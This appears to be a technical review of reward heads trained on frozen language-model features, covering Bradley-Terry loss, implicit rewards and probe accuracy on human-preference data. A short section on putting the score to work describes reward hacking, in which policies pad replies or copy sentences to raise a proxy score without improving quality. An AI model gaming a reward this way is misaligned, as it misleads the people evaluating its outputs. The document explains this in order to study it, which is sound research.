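# What Reward Heads on Frozen Representations Can and Cannot Learn About Human Preferences

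## What a reward head is and how it is trained

A reward head is a small function that turns the internal state of a language model into a single number, a score for how good a piece of text is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its replies. People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that score well. The reward head is the last part of the reward model. Everything before it is an ordinary language model, usually already trained on a large body of text.

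The usual practice is to train the language model further, together with the head. The alternative is to freeze the language model, leaving its weights unchanged and training only the head. Freezing takes much less compute and makes for a cleaner experiment, because the head can use only what the model already represents. If a single weight vector on a frozen model predicts human choices, then the model already contained information about those choices, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, before any training on comparisons.

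### From two replies to two scores

Reward heads are trained on comparisons between replies. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes in steady couplets, the other more loosely. Neither is the correct answer, but a reader can still prefer one, and the label records only that choice. The resulting training example consists of the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

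To score a poem, the developer runs the language model over the prompt and the poem together. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, computes a vector called a hidden state for each token. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. A poem of a hundred tokens gives a hundred vectors per layer, but the head takes only one vector as input, so the developer reduces them to one, a step called pooling.

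Most reward models use the hidden state at the last token because, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) explains, each token's state in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the final state can contain information from the entire reply. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and in use. The main alternative is to average the hidden states over the tokens.

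Evidence is mixed on whether the last token's hidden state or an average across tokens works better. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) compared four kinds of pooling in a fine-tuned reward model built on LLaMA, and the last token gave the best results throughout. The end-of-sequence marker, one position later, did clearly worse, apparently because it never appeared in LLaMA's original training. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested methods for finding the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong, and there averaging usually did better. On one benchmark, with hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B, averaging reached 39% accuracy, compared with 29% for the last token. The paper's explanation is that the final token's state mostly reflects what comes next.

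Fine-tuning may explain much of the disagreement. A model whose weights are being trained can learn to gather whatever the head needs at the last position. A frozen model's last position holds whatever helped it predict the next token, which may not include a judgment of the reply. So pooling probably matters more for frozen features than ordinary reward modelling practice suggests. *AdaJudge* (2026) combines a learned form of pooling with the last token, which it treats as crucial for reasoning tasks, and an average, which captures style and coherence.

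Once there is one vector $h$ for the reply, a linear head computes

$$r = w \cdot h.$$

The reward head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. For Llama-3.2-1B, it has 2,048 weights and no other parameters.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose the head gives the first goldfish poem 1.2 and the second 0.2. To learn from a human choice, the developer needs a rule that turns these scores into a probability. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength and says that an item wins with probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Taking the strength to be $e^r$ gives

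$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For the two poems the strengths are about 3.32 and 1.22, so the first wins with probability 3.32/4.54, or about 0.73.

Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices probable. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the head scores the first poem one point higher than the second, the loss is 0.31 when the reader chose the first poem and 1.31 when the reader chose the second. If the head gives both poems the same score, the loss is 0.69 whichever poem the reader chose.

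How much a training pair changes the weights depends on $1 - \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, the probability that the head assigns to the wrong outcome. Pairs that the head orders incorrectly therefore have a larger effect than pairs with similar scores, and a mislabeled pair keeps this larger effect for as long as the head disagrees with its label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect as largest for pairs with similar scores and fading as the model grows confident, which is true only for pairs that the head already orders correctly.

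For a linear head on frozen features, the score gap is $w \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$, so training is logistic regression on difference vectors. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Under ordinary gradient descent, each pair moves $w$ in the direction from the rejected hidden state to the chosen one. The trained $w$ is therefore its initial value plus a weighted sum of the differences in the training data.

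This procedure does not fix what a score means on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the score of every reply to that prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. If 100 is added to the scores of both goldfish poems, the first still wins with probability 0.73. So a poem with a score of 1.2 is not necessarily better than a piece of tax advice with a score of 0.9, and a score of 1.2 does not mean the poem is good. The size of the gap between the two poems' scores is meaningful under the model. Doubling both scores widens the gap from 1 to 2 and raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

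The Bradley-Terry model provides a convenient loss function, but it relies on a rough assumption about how people choose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the model assigns each reply to a given prompt one fixed utility and attributes the randomness to the annotators' choices. Zhao treats this as a local approximation, since real labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, expertise and disagreement about values.

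### Three ways to train the same head

The loss above leaves open which numbers it may change, and there are three common answers.

Full fine-tuning is the oldest of these methods for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) put a randomly initialized linear layer on the final embedding of a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and trained the result as a reward model. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the loss was the four-way version of Bradley-Terry. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to steer the style of a story, and they used up to 60,000 for summaries. The labels were noisy. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and of Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

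The design has barely changed since. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for cultural propriety, puts a randomly initialized linear head on the last token of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trains head and model together. Lambert still gives this as the default architecture. Training the two together changes the model's hidden states as well as the head's weights, so a good result is weak evidence of what the original model represented.

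The second option keeps the model frozen and trains a linear head. This head is mathematically the same as a linear probe, which interpretability researchers use to test what a model's hidden states contain. The developer can compute the hidden states once, store them, and train the head in moments. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how well such a head can perform on a favourable task. Its method, SWIFT, uses the hidden states from every layer to compute a linear score and a linear gate for each token. It then averages the scores, using the gates as weights. The gates pass through a sigmoid, so the method is not strictly linear. SWIFT has between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters, while the reward models in the paper's comparison have roughly 7 to 13 billion.

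The test was to pick one of 64 sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems, written by Llama-3.1-8B. A single random sample was right 47.2% of the time. The best off-the-shelf reward model raised that to 53.4%, and SWIFT raised it to 62.6%. SWIFT had the advantage of training on solutions from the same generator, but a large reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on such solutions reached only 50.2%. SWIFT's labels recorded whether the final answer was correct, so these results don't show how well it would predict what people like. A language model may well represent errors in a derivation more clearly than whether people would like a poem.

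The third option also freezes the model but replaces the weight vector with a small neural network, which can respond to combinations of features. Results vary widely. *OR Else* (2026) trained a network of about a million parameters on the last hidden state of a frozen, compressed Llama-3.2-1B, using 8,000 preference pairs. The network ranked only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly. However, the head served as a fixed reward for comparing optimization methods and was not tuned for accuracy, so this figure is poor evidence of what better features or longer training would achieve.

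*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful comparison. It compares a three-layer network with under 0.6 million parameters, trained on frozen hidden states from Gemma-2B, with Gemma-2B reward models fine-tuned using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices inside the model instead of all its weights. A training and evaluation run took 33 seconds on one graphics card for the small network and 4,755 seconds for the fine-tuned model. The two performed about equally on prompts about harmlessness. On prompts about helpfulness, the fine-tuned model did better and gained more from additional and cleaner labels. The small network matched or beat it when there were few labels or when at least 40% of the labels were wrong. This is roughly what one would expect, because a small head on fixed features has less capacity to fit noise and less room to improve when the labels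 are good. The labels came from a stronger reward model standing in for human annotators, so the comparison measures how well each set-up imitates that model.

Some systems mix the approaches. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) keeps the language-model part of a reward model frozen and updates only the head during reinforcement learning. The stated reasons are that this takes less compute and that earlier work found retraining only the last layer of a network can make it more robust.

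### Putting the score to work

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Since the replies all answer the same prompt, the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ has no effect on which one scores highest.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Ziegler and colleagues did not optimize the raw score. They used

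$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\rho$ the model it started from. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a certain reply, that reply pays a penalty of $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It preserves some variety, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a penalty of this kind in 2026.

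The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The constant $c(x)$ cancels here too, but the size of the gaps between scores matters a great deal. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1 and used $\beta = 0.1$ for news summaries. At the optimum, a reply that scores one standard deviation above another has its relative odds multiplied by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the formula shows how much a modest error in the score can change a reply's odds.

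Reward hacking, also called overoptimization, happens when optimization finds such errors. The learned score is a proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to represent is the true reward. A policy hacks the reward when it raises the proxy but leaves the true reward unchanged or lower, for instance by writing longer and more confident replies that are no more helpful. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is the wrong target.

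Sometimes the labels are more at fault than the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers on 60,000 labels, and the summarizers learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Most of the summaries were accurate, 26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news, but the researchers had not meant to teach the policy to copy.

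### Three separate questions

Saying that a reward head "works" can mean several things, which discussions often don't separate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) distinguishes between what a reward model recovers from comparisons and what makes it a good guide for later training. For frozen features, it helps to divide the question further into whether a head can predict preferences from the features at all, whether those predictions generalize to new data, and whether they stay accurate when the reward is optimized.

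If annotators tended to choose the longer reply, a head that has learned only to reward length will have fairly high pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. It will also seem to transfer to a new dataset whose annotators like long replies. But a policy optimized against this head will learn to pad its replies.

Each question therefore needs its own test. Reading needs held-out pairs from the same source, and transfer needs pairs with different prompts, writers or labelling rules. Optimization needs an independent measure of quality, taken while the proxy reward rises. The comparison by Sun and colleagues mainly tests reading, with a model's labels in place of human ones. SWIFT's best-of-64 result involves some optimization pressure, but it measures correctness, which is easier to check than taste. The 60–61% in *OR Else* is accuracy on the training pairs, so it doesn't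 answer any of the three questions. Reading comes first because a head that cannot recover preference from the features has nothing to transfer. How much it can recover depends partly on what a weighted sum can express.

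## What a linear head on fixed features can represent

A linear head can produce only some rankings of replies, whatever its weights, and training selects one of them. The mathematics of both the possible rankings and the selection is fairly well understood because training the head with the language model frozen is ordinary logistic regression.

### Training as logistic regression

For training pair $i$, let $d_i = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$ be the difference between the two hidden states. With $n$ pairs, the average loss is

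$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot d_i}\right).$$

To check that this loss is convex, take any direction $v$ in the space of weights. The curvature of the loss along $v$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,(v \cdot d_i)^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot d_i).$$

Every term is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the curvature is never negative. The loss can still have flat directions $v$, where $v \cdot d_i = 0$ for every pair. The comparisons do not constrain the weights along these directions, which matters once a policy starts to optimize the score.

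Convexity makes failures easier to interpret. If a well-trained linear head still orders many of its training pairs incorrectly, the cause must be the features, the labels or the linear form of the head, and a different starting point or longer training won't help. A fine-tuned reward model doesn't have this guarantee, because its hidden states change along with the head.

Training pairs are linearly separable if some weight vector $w$ orders them all correctly, meaning $w \cdot d_i > 0$ for every pair. No such vector exists if some of the $d_i$, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero, because the sum of the products $w \cdot d_i$, multiplied by the same numbers, would have to be both positive and zero. Gordan's theorem (1873) shows that such a vector exists in every other case.

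When there are many more features than pairs, cancellation is unlikely. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that the data are then separable with high probability. For example, with 1,000 pairs and the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B, some $w$ gives every pair a score gap of exactly 1 if the difference vectors are linearly independent. Reversing a label only flips the sign of its $d_i$, so such a $w$ would exist even if the labels were random. Perfect training accuracy here is therefore no evidence that the features contain information about human preferences, and that evidence can only come from held-out pairs.

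### Which weights training finds

On separable data there is no best weight vector. If a head already orders every pair correctly, doubling its weights widens every gap and lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent this direction is that of the max-margin vector

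$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot d_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smallest score gap in the training set as large as possible. Training moves the weights toward it because the loss falls off exponentially as gaps grow, even though the loss has no explicit term for the smallest gap. A pair with a gap of 5 contributes about 0.0067 to the loss, and a pair with a gap of 10 contributes about 0.000045, roughly 150 times less. Late in training, the pairs with the smallest gaps therefore supply nearly all of the gradient, which keeps turning the weight vector in a direction that widens those gaps.

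The head turns toward the max-margin direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that, for almost all datasets, its distance from that direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total. The loss falls much faster, in proportion to $1/t$, so a head can have a tiny training loss and still be some way from its final direction.

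Standard results guarantee that predictors with large margins generalize well, as the review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. These guarantees apply only to new pairs from the same source. They also weaken when some labels are wrong, because a head that separates the data must fit every wrong label, which usually leaves a small margin.

The learned weights also depend on the optimizer. Developers usually train reward models with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends toward a different max-margin vector, one that limits the largest single weight instead of the overall length. Suppose the training set is a single pair with $d = (0.8, 0.2)$. Gradient descent from zero gives the two features weights in the ratio 4 to 1, while the Adam variant in the paper weights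 them equally. Both heads rank the training pair correctly, but they rank a new pair with difference $(0.3, -0.6)$ in opposite orders, because weights of $(0.8, 0.2)$ give a gap of $+0.12$ and weights of $(1, 1)$ give $-0.3$.

Small details of training can change this. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam converges to the ordinary max-margin direction if its stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero, stays fixed. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam uses one example per step, the direction it converges to depends on the dataset. Developers also stop training early or penalize large weights, and with a fixed penalty the solution is generally not the max-margin one. The max-margin direction is therefore best treated as a tendency and a rough guide to what a real head has learned.

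### Preferences that run in a circle

If each reply to a prompt gets a single score, and reply A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry rewards therefore cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For a linear head, the difference vectors $h_A - h_B$, $h_B - h_C$ and $h_C - h_A$ add up to zero, so by Gordan's theorem no weight vector can have a positive dot product with all three. Better features, fine-tuning or a larger head can't remove this limit as long as each reply gets one score.

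The Bradley-Terry model also restricts how strong the preferences can be. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that some reward fits the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each comparison has log-odds of about 1. For a reward to fit, the log-odds of A over C must be about 2, which is a probability of 88%. If people choose A over C only 73% of the time, no reward reproduces all three probabilities, even though the choices are consistent with the ranking A, B, C.

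*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested the limit on artificial cycles built from the UltraFeedback dataset. One cycle ranked honesty above truthfulness, truthfulness above helpfulness, and helpfulness above honesty. Bradley-Terry reward models based on Gemma-2B scored between 50.0% and 62.9% on the four datasets. A ranking of three replies can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the ceiling is 67% if the comparisons are equally common. The paper compares the scores to random guessing, but three of the four were within about five points of this ceiling.

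Their alternative gives each reply a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version, the vector has two entries, and the log-odds that reply $i$ beats reply $j$ are

$$s_{ij} = v_{i,1}v_{j,2} - v_{i,2}v_{j,1}.$$

For vectors of length 1, this is the sine of the angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. Three replies spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle therefore form a cycle in which each reply beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of about 70%. If the second entry is the same constant for every reply, the formula reduces to a difference of two scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The vector model scored 100% on all four datasets. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so this is good evidence that the model can represent cycles but weaker evidence that it would find them in new data.

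How much this limit matters in practice depends on how often people's preferences are cyclic, which is uncertain. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites several studies that report cycles in human choices, but notes that researchers have debated how common they are. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that a person's choices can form a cycle when they attend to different aspects in different comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that cycles can also appear when a dataset pools people whose individual rankings are consistent.

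Rates of cyclic judgments are more firmly established for language models as judges, which matters because models label many preference datasets. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates may not apply to people.

A preference cycle requires at least three replies to the same prompt, so a dataset with only two replies per prompt cannot contain one. For such data, the transitivity of a linear head's scores is probably a minor reason for its errors. Preferences that depend on the prompt are likely a more common problem.

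### Features of the prompt

A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both replies, so its entry in $d_i$ is zero. It has no effect on the score gap, and training never changes its weight. Such a feature can only add the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt, as the constant $c(x)$ did earlier. The prompt can affect a linear head's ranking only through features that combine it with the reply.

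Suppose some prompts ask for an explanation ($t = +1$) and the rest ask for a quick fact ($t = -1$). Each prompt has one long reply ($l = +1$) and one short reply ($l = -1$). People like long explanations and short facts, so they always prefer the reply with $t \cdot l = +1$.

| Prompt type | Preferred reply | Difference in $t$ | Difference in $l$ | Difference in $t \cdot l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
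| $t = +1$ | long | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| $t = -1$ | short | 0 | −2 | +2 |

A head that uses only $t$ and $l$ has a score gap of $2w_l$ on explanation prompts and $-2w_l$ on fact prompts. If $w_l$ is positive, the head gets every explanation prompt right and every fact prompt wrong, and if $w_l$ is negative, the reverse. With equal numbers of each type, its accuracy is 50% either way. Training ends at $w_l = 0$, where the head gives both replies to a prompt the same score. A head that uses the product $t \cdot l$ scores 100% with a positive weight on that feature alone.

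The failure is harder to notice when the prompt types are unbalanced. If 80% of the training prompts ask for explanations, the best head on $t$ and $l$ has $w_l \approx 0.69$ and an accuracy of 80%. The head has only learned to reward length, so it is wrong on every prompt that asks for a fact, but its accuracy makes it look like a fairly good reward model.

The limit therefore depends on the features as much as on the head. The head is linear in the hidden state, but the hidden state is a nonlinear function of the text. The model's layers can multiply features together, and the state at the end of a reply depends on the prompt as well. A language model may well compute something like $t \cdot l$, since whether a reply suits the question helps predict what comes next. If the hidden state contains $t$ and $l$ but not their product, a nonlinear head can compute it, though whether such heads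 predict human choices better has to be measured. No head can recover $t$ if the hidden state contains no information about it.

### How one comparison changes other scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied how training on one pair affects the scores of replies outside the training set. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed, partly because earlier reward models with a frozen language model had performed well. One gradient step on one pair then adds a multiple of $h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$ to the weights, and the score of any new reply changes by

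$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the head gave to the wrong outcome before the step. The angle brackets stand for the same weighted sum as the dot in $w \cdot h$.

For example, let $h_{\text{chosen}} = (1, 0.2)$, $h_{\text{rejected}} = (0.4, 0.8)$ and $h_{\text{new}} = (0.9, 0.1)$. The difference between the chosen and rejected states is $(0.6, -0.6)$, and its inner product with the new state is $0.54 - 0.06 = 0.48$. If the head gave both training replies the same score before the update, then $g = 0.5$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the new reply's score by 0.024. For another new reply with state $(0.3, 0.9)$, close to the rejected one, the inner product is $-0.36$, so its score falls by 0.018.

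The wording of a new reply affects its score only through the reply's hidden state. If a reply and its paraphrase have nearly the same hidden state, training on a comparison that raises the score of one raises the score of the other by nearly the same amount. This is a good reason to expect linear heads to work on new wording.

The gap between a linear head's scores for two responses can be no larger than $\|w\|$ times the distance between their hidden states. If a correct proof and a proof with one subtle error have almost the same hidden state, the head can separate them only with very large weights, which also magnify other small differences.

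### Rewards made of log-probabilities

Razin and colleagues compared this behaviour with that of implicit reward models, which have no head. These come from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula from the previous section for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

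$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is again the starting model. The constant $c(x)$ cancels in any comparison, so any language model trained from $\rho$ can act as a reward model. It gives a high score to a reply that has become more probable. As *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) explains, this score is a sum over tokens, with each token adding the change in its own log-probability.

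*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that implicit reward models transfer poorly to other datasets. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained explicit reward models, which have a head, and implicit ones on the same comparisons, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equal on held-out pairs from the training source, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

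The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new replies for two further rounds of DPO. The policy trained with the explicit model reached a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, while the policy trained with the other model reached 11.1%. Both kinds of reward model were fully fine-tuned, so these results compare ways of computing the score and don't directly test frozen features.

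Razin and colleagues traced the gap to how an implicit model's score depends on particular tokens. A language model turns its hidden state into next-token probabilities with the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. If the hidden states are fixed, training can change only this matrix. Suppose the training replies are single words, and people prefer "yes" to "no". Training on this comparison shifts the row for "yes" in the direction of the prompt's hidden state, shifts the row for "no" in the opposite direction, and leaves all other rows unchanged. If the test replies are "sure" and "never", their rows have not changed, so the model gives both words the same implicit reward. A linear head can do better if the hidden state after "sure" resembles the one after "yes".

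Theorem 2 in the paper proves this, assuming fixed hidden states, one-token training replies, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. The implicit model and the linear head then both reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs of one-token replies unseen in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, with ties counting as half. The linear head eventually gets at least as many of these pairs right as the max-margin vector does, which follows from the result of Soudry and colleagues.

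The guarantee for the head depends on the features. If the hidden states place "sure" near "yes" and "never" near "no", the max-margin vector will probably rank them correctly. The theorem gives no guarantee without that structure, so someone still has to measure whether the hidden states have it.

An implicit reward model can do worse than chance on longer replies. For these, the update compares every token of the new reply with every token of the training replies, and each comparison has its own coefficient. The coefficient for the chosen reply is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, most likely when either token would fit in the other's place.

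Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3 and a third word 0.2. If "yes" was the chosen word and "sure" is the new word being scored, the formula gives a coefficient of $0.38 - 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.42$, where 0.38 is the sum of the squared probabilities. If the two hidden states are similar, this term lowers the score of "sure" because people preferred "yes". Since the probabilities must sum to 1, a synonym's score can fall when the original word's score rises.

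### What the experiments test

Razin and colleagues first tested this on a very simple task. They took prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement and wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree. For example, "In my view, the answer is yes" was a chosen reply and "My judgement: no" was a rejected one. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on paraphrases of the replies, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

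Both kinds of model had perfect accuracy on the original replies. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were again perfectly accurate, while the implicit models had an accuracy of 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones, which means they ranked nearly every pair backwards. The theorem predicts 50% in its simpler setting, so this result fits better with the negative coefficients that can arise in longer replies.

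In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used more realistic data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback, labeled by GPT-4, or 1,000 comparisons of solutions to math problems. Average pairwise accuracy was as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
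| Chat | Same chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Same chat, replies in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Same chat, replies in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
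| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models did better whenever the wording or language changed but the meaning stayed the same, though paraphrasing still lowered their scores by more than six points. They had no general advantage when the subject changed. On one of the two mathematics tests, models trained on chat did much worse with a head than without one, and they did somewhat worse on code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

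This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues, who found that explicit models nearly always transferred better. The results probably differ because the two papers tested different changes in the data. Lin and colleagues moved between datasets of chat, summaries and answers to questions, and left code and reasoning to future work. A head trained on one kind of chat may transfer well to another kind but judge proofs poorly.

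Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they have to learn to write good replies as well as recognize them. They trained both kinds of model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. On new graphs, the implicit model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit model 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not write a single valid route.

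All of these experiments trained the whole language model with Adam, while the theory assumes fixed hidden states and plain gradient descent, so the results support the account of frozen heads only indirectly. Fine-tuning can move the hidden states of paraphrases closer together, so a fine-tuned model's success doesn't show that they were close before training.

Razin and colleagues report one test of frozen features, in a footnote. For the agreement task, they computed the max-margin vector from the hidden states of the original models, before any reward training. It ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% for base models. So for this task, the hidden states already had the structure that the theorem requires. But "certainly" and "nope" are nearly opposites, while the two replies a person has to choose between are usually much more alike.

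## How well probes predict human choices from one reply at a time

A deployed reward head usually scores one reply at a time. To measure how much of human preference it could recover from frozen features, the natural test is to train a probe that scores each reply separately, then count how many new pairs it orders as people did. A head trained on prompts that ask the model to compare two replies could not score a single reply on its own.

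In the best-controlled experiment of this kind, a linear probe matches the human choice in 61.5% of pairs and a small neural network in 64.9%. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% because of mistakes that are easy to make, one of which may also explain other high accuracies in the literature.

### A controlled measurement

The comparisons come from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they picked the more helpful reply, while in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At one stage, roughly 20 people produced about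 80% of the data, so the labels reflect the taste of a fairly small group.

Kirin (2026), in *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes on frozen features from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small looped transformer that passes its hidden states through the same layers four times. Kirin averaged the states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, then trained the probes on 32,000 pairs and tested them on 8,000 others. The results are from the third version of the paper, dated November 2026.

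| Method | Input | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer reply | Length only | 52.9% |
| Linear probe | Each reply separately | 61.5% |
| Small neural network | Each reply separately | 64.9% |
| Small neural network | Both replies together | 65.6% |

With 8,000 test pairs, the sampling error on each probe's accuracy is about one percentage point either way. The linear probe is clearly more accurate than chance or always picking the longer reply, but it may still rely on surface cues other than length.

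The neural network that reads one reply at a time is 3.4 points more accurate than the linear probe. The extra accuracy may come from combinations of features, such as whether a long reply suits the kind of question, but Kirin did not test this. Both networks read the same 512 summary features, and Kirin fixed the data, the range of settings and the rule for judging the outcome before training either. The best settings lay at the edge of that range, so a wider search might find a somewhat better network.

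Reading both replies together adds only 0.7 points, and Kirin leaves open whether this gain is real. Two secondary comparisons did not support a gain of more than one point. On this evidence, a reward head loses little by scoring replies separately.

These results come from one small model, two fine-tuned variants of it, and one dataset. Averaging over tokens also discards information about where in a reply something happens. The results are therefore best read as a measure of how much simple heads can easily extract from this model about human preferences. A larger model may well represent more of what people like.

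### How the same features once gave 95.2%

The first version, from April 2026, reported three results. A network of about 5 million parameters that read both replies scored 95.2% on 8,552 test pairs. A linear probe on the difference between the two replies' hidden states scored 84.5%, and a linear probe that labelled single replies as chosen or rejected scored 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin concluded that the model represents preference mainly as a comparison between replies. Three controls removed nearly all of the gap between the pairwise and single-reply scores.

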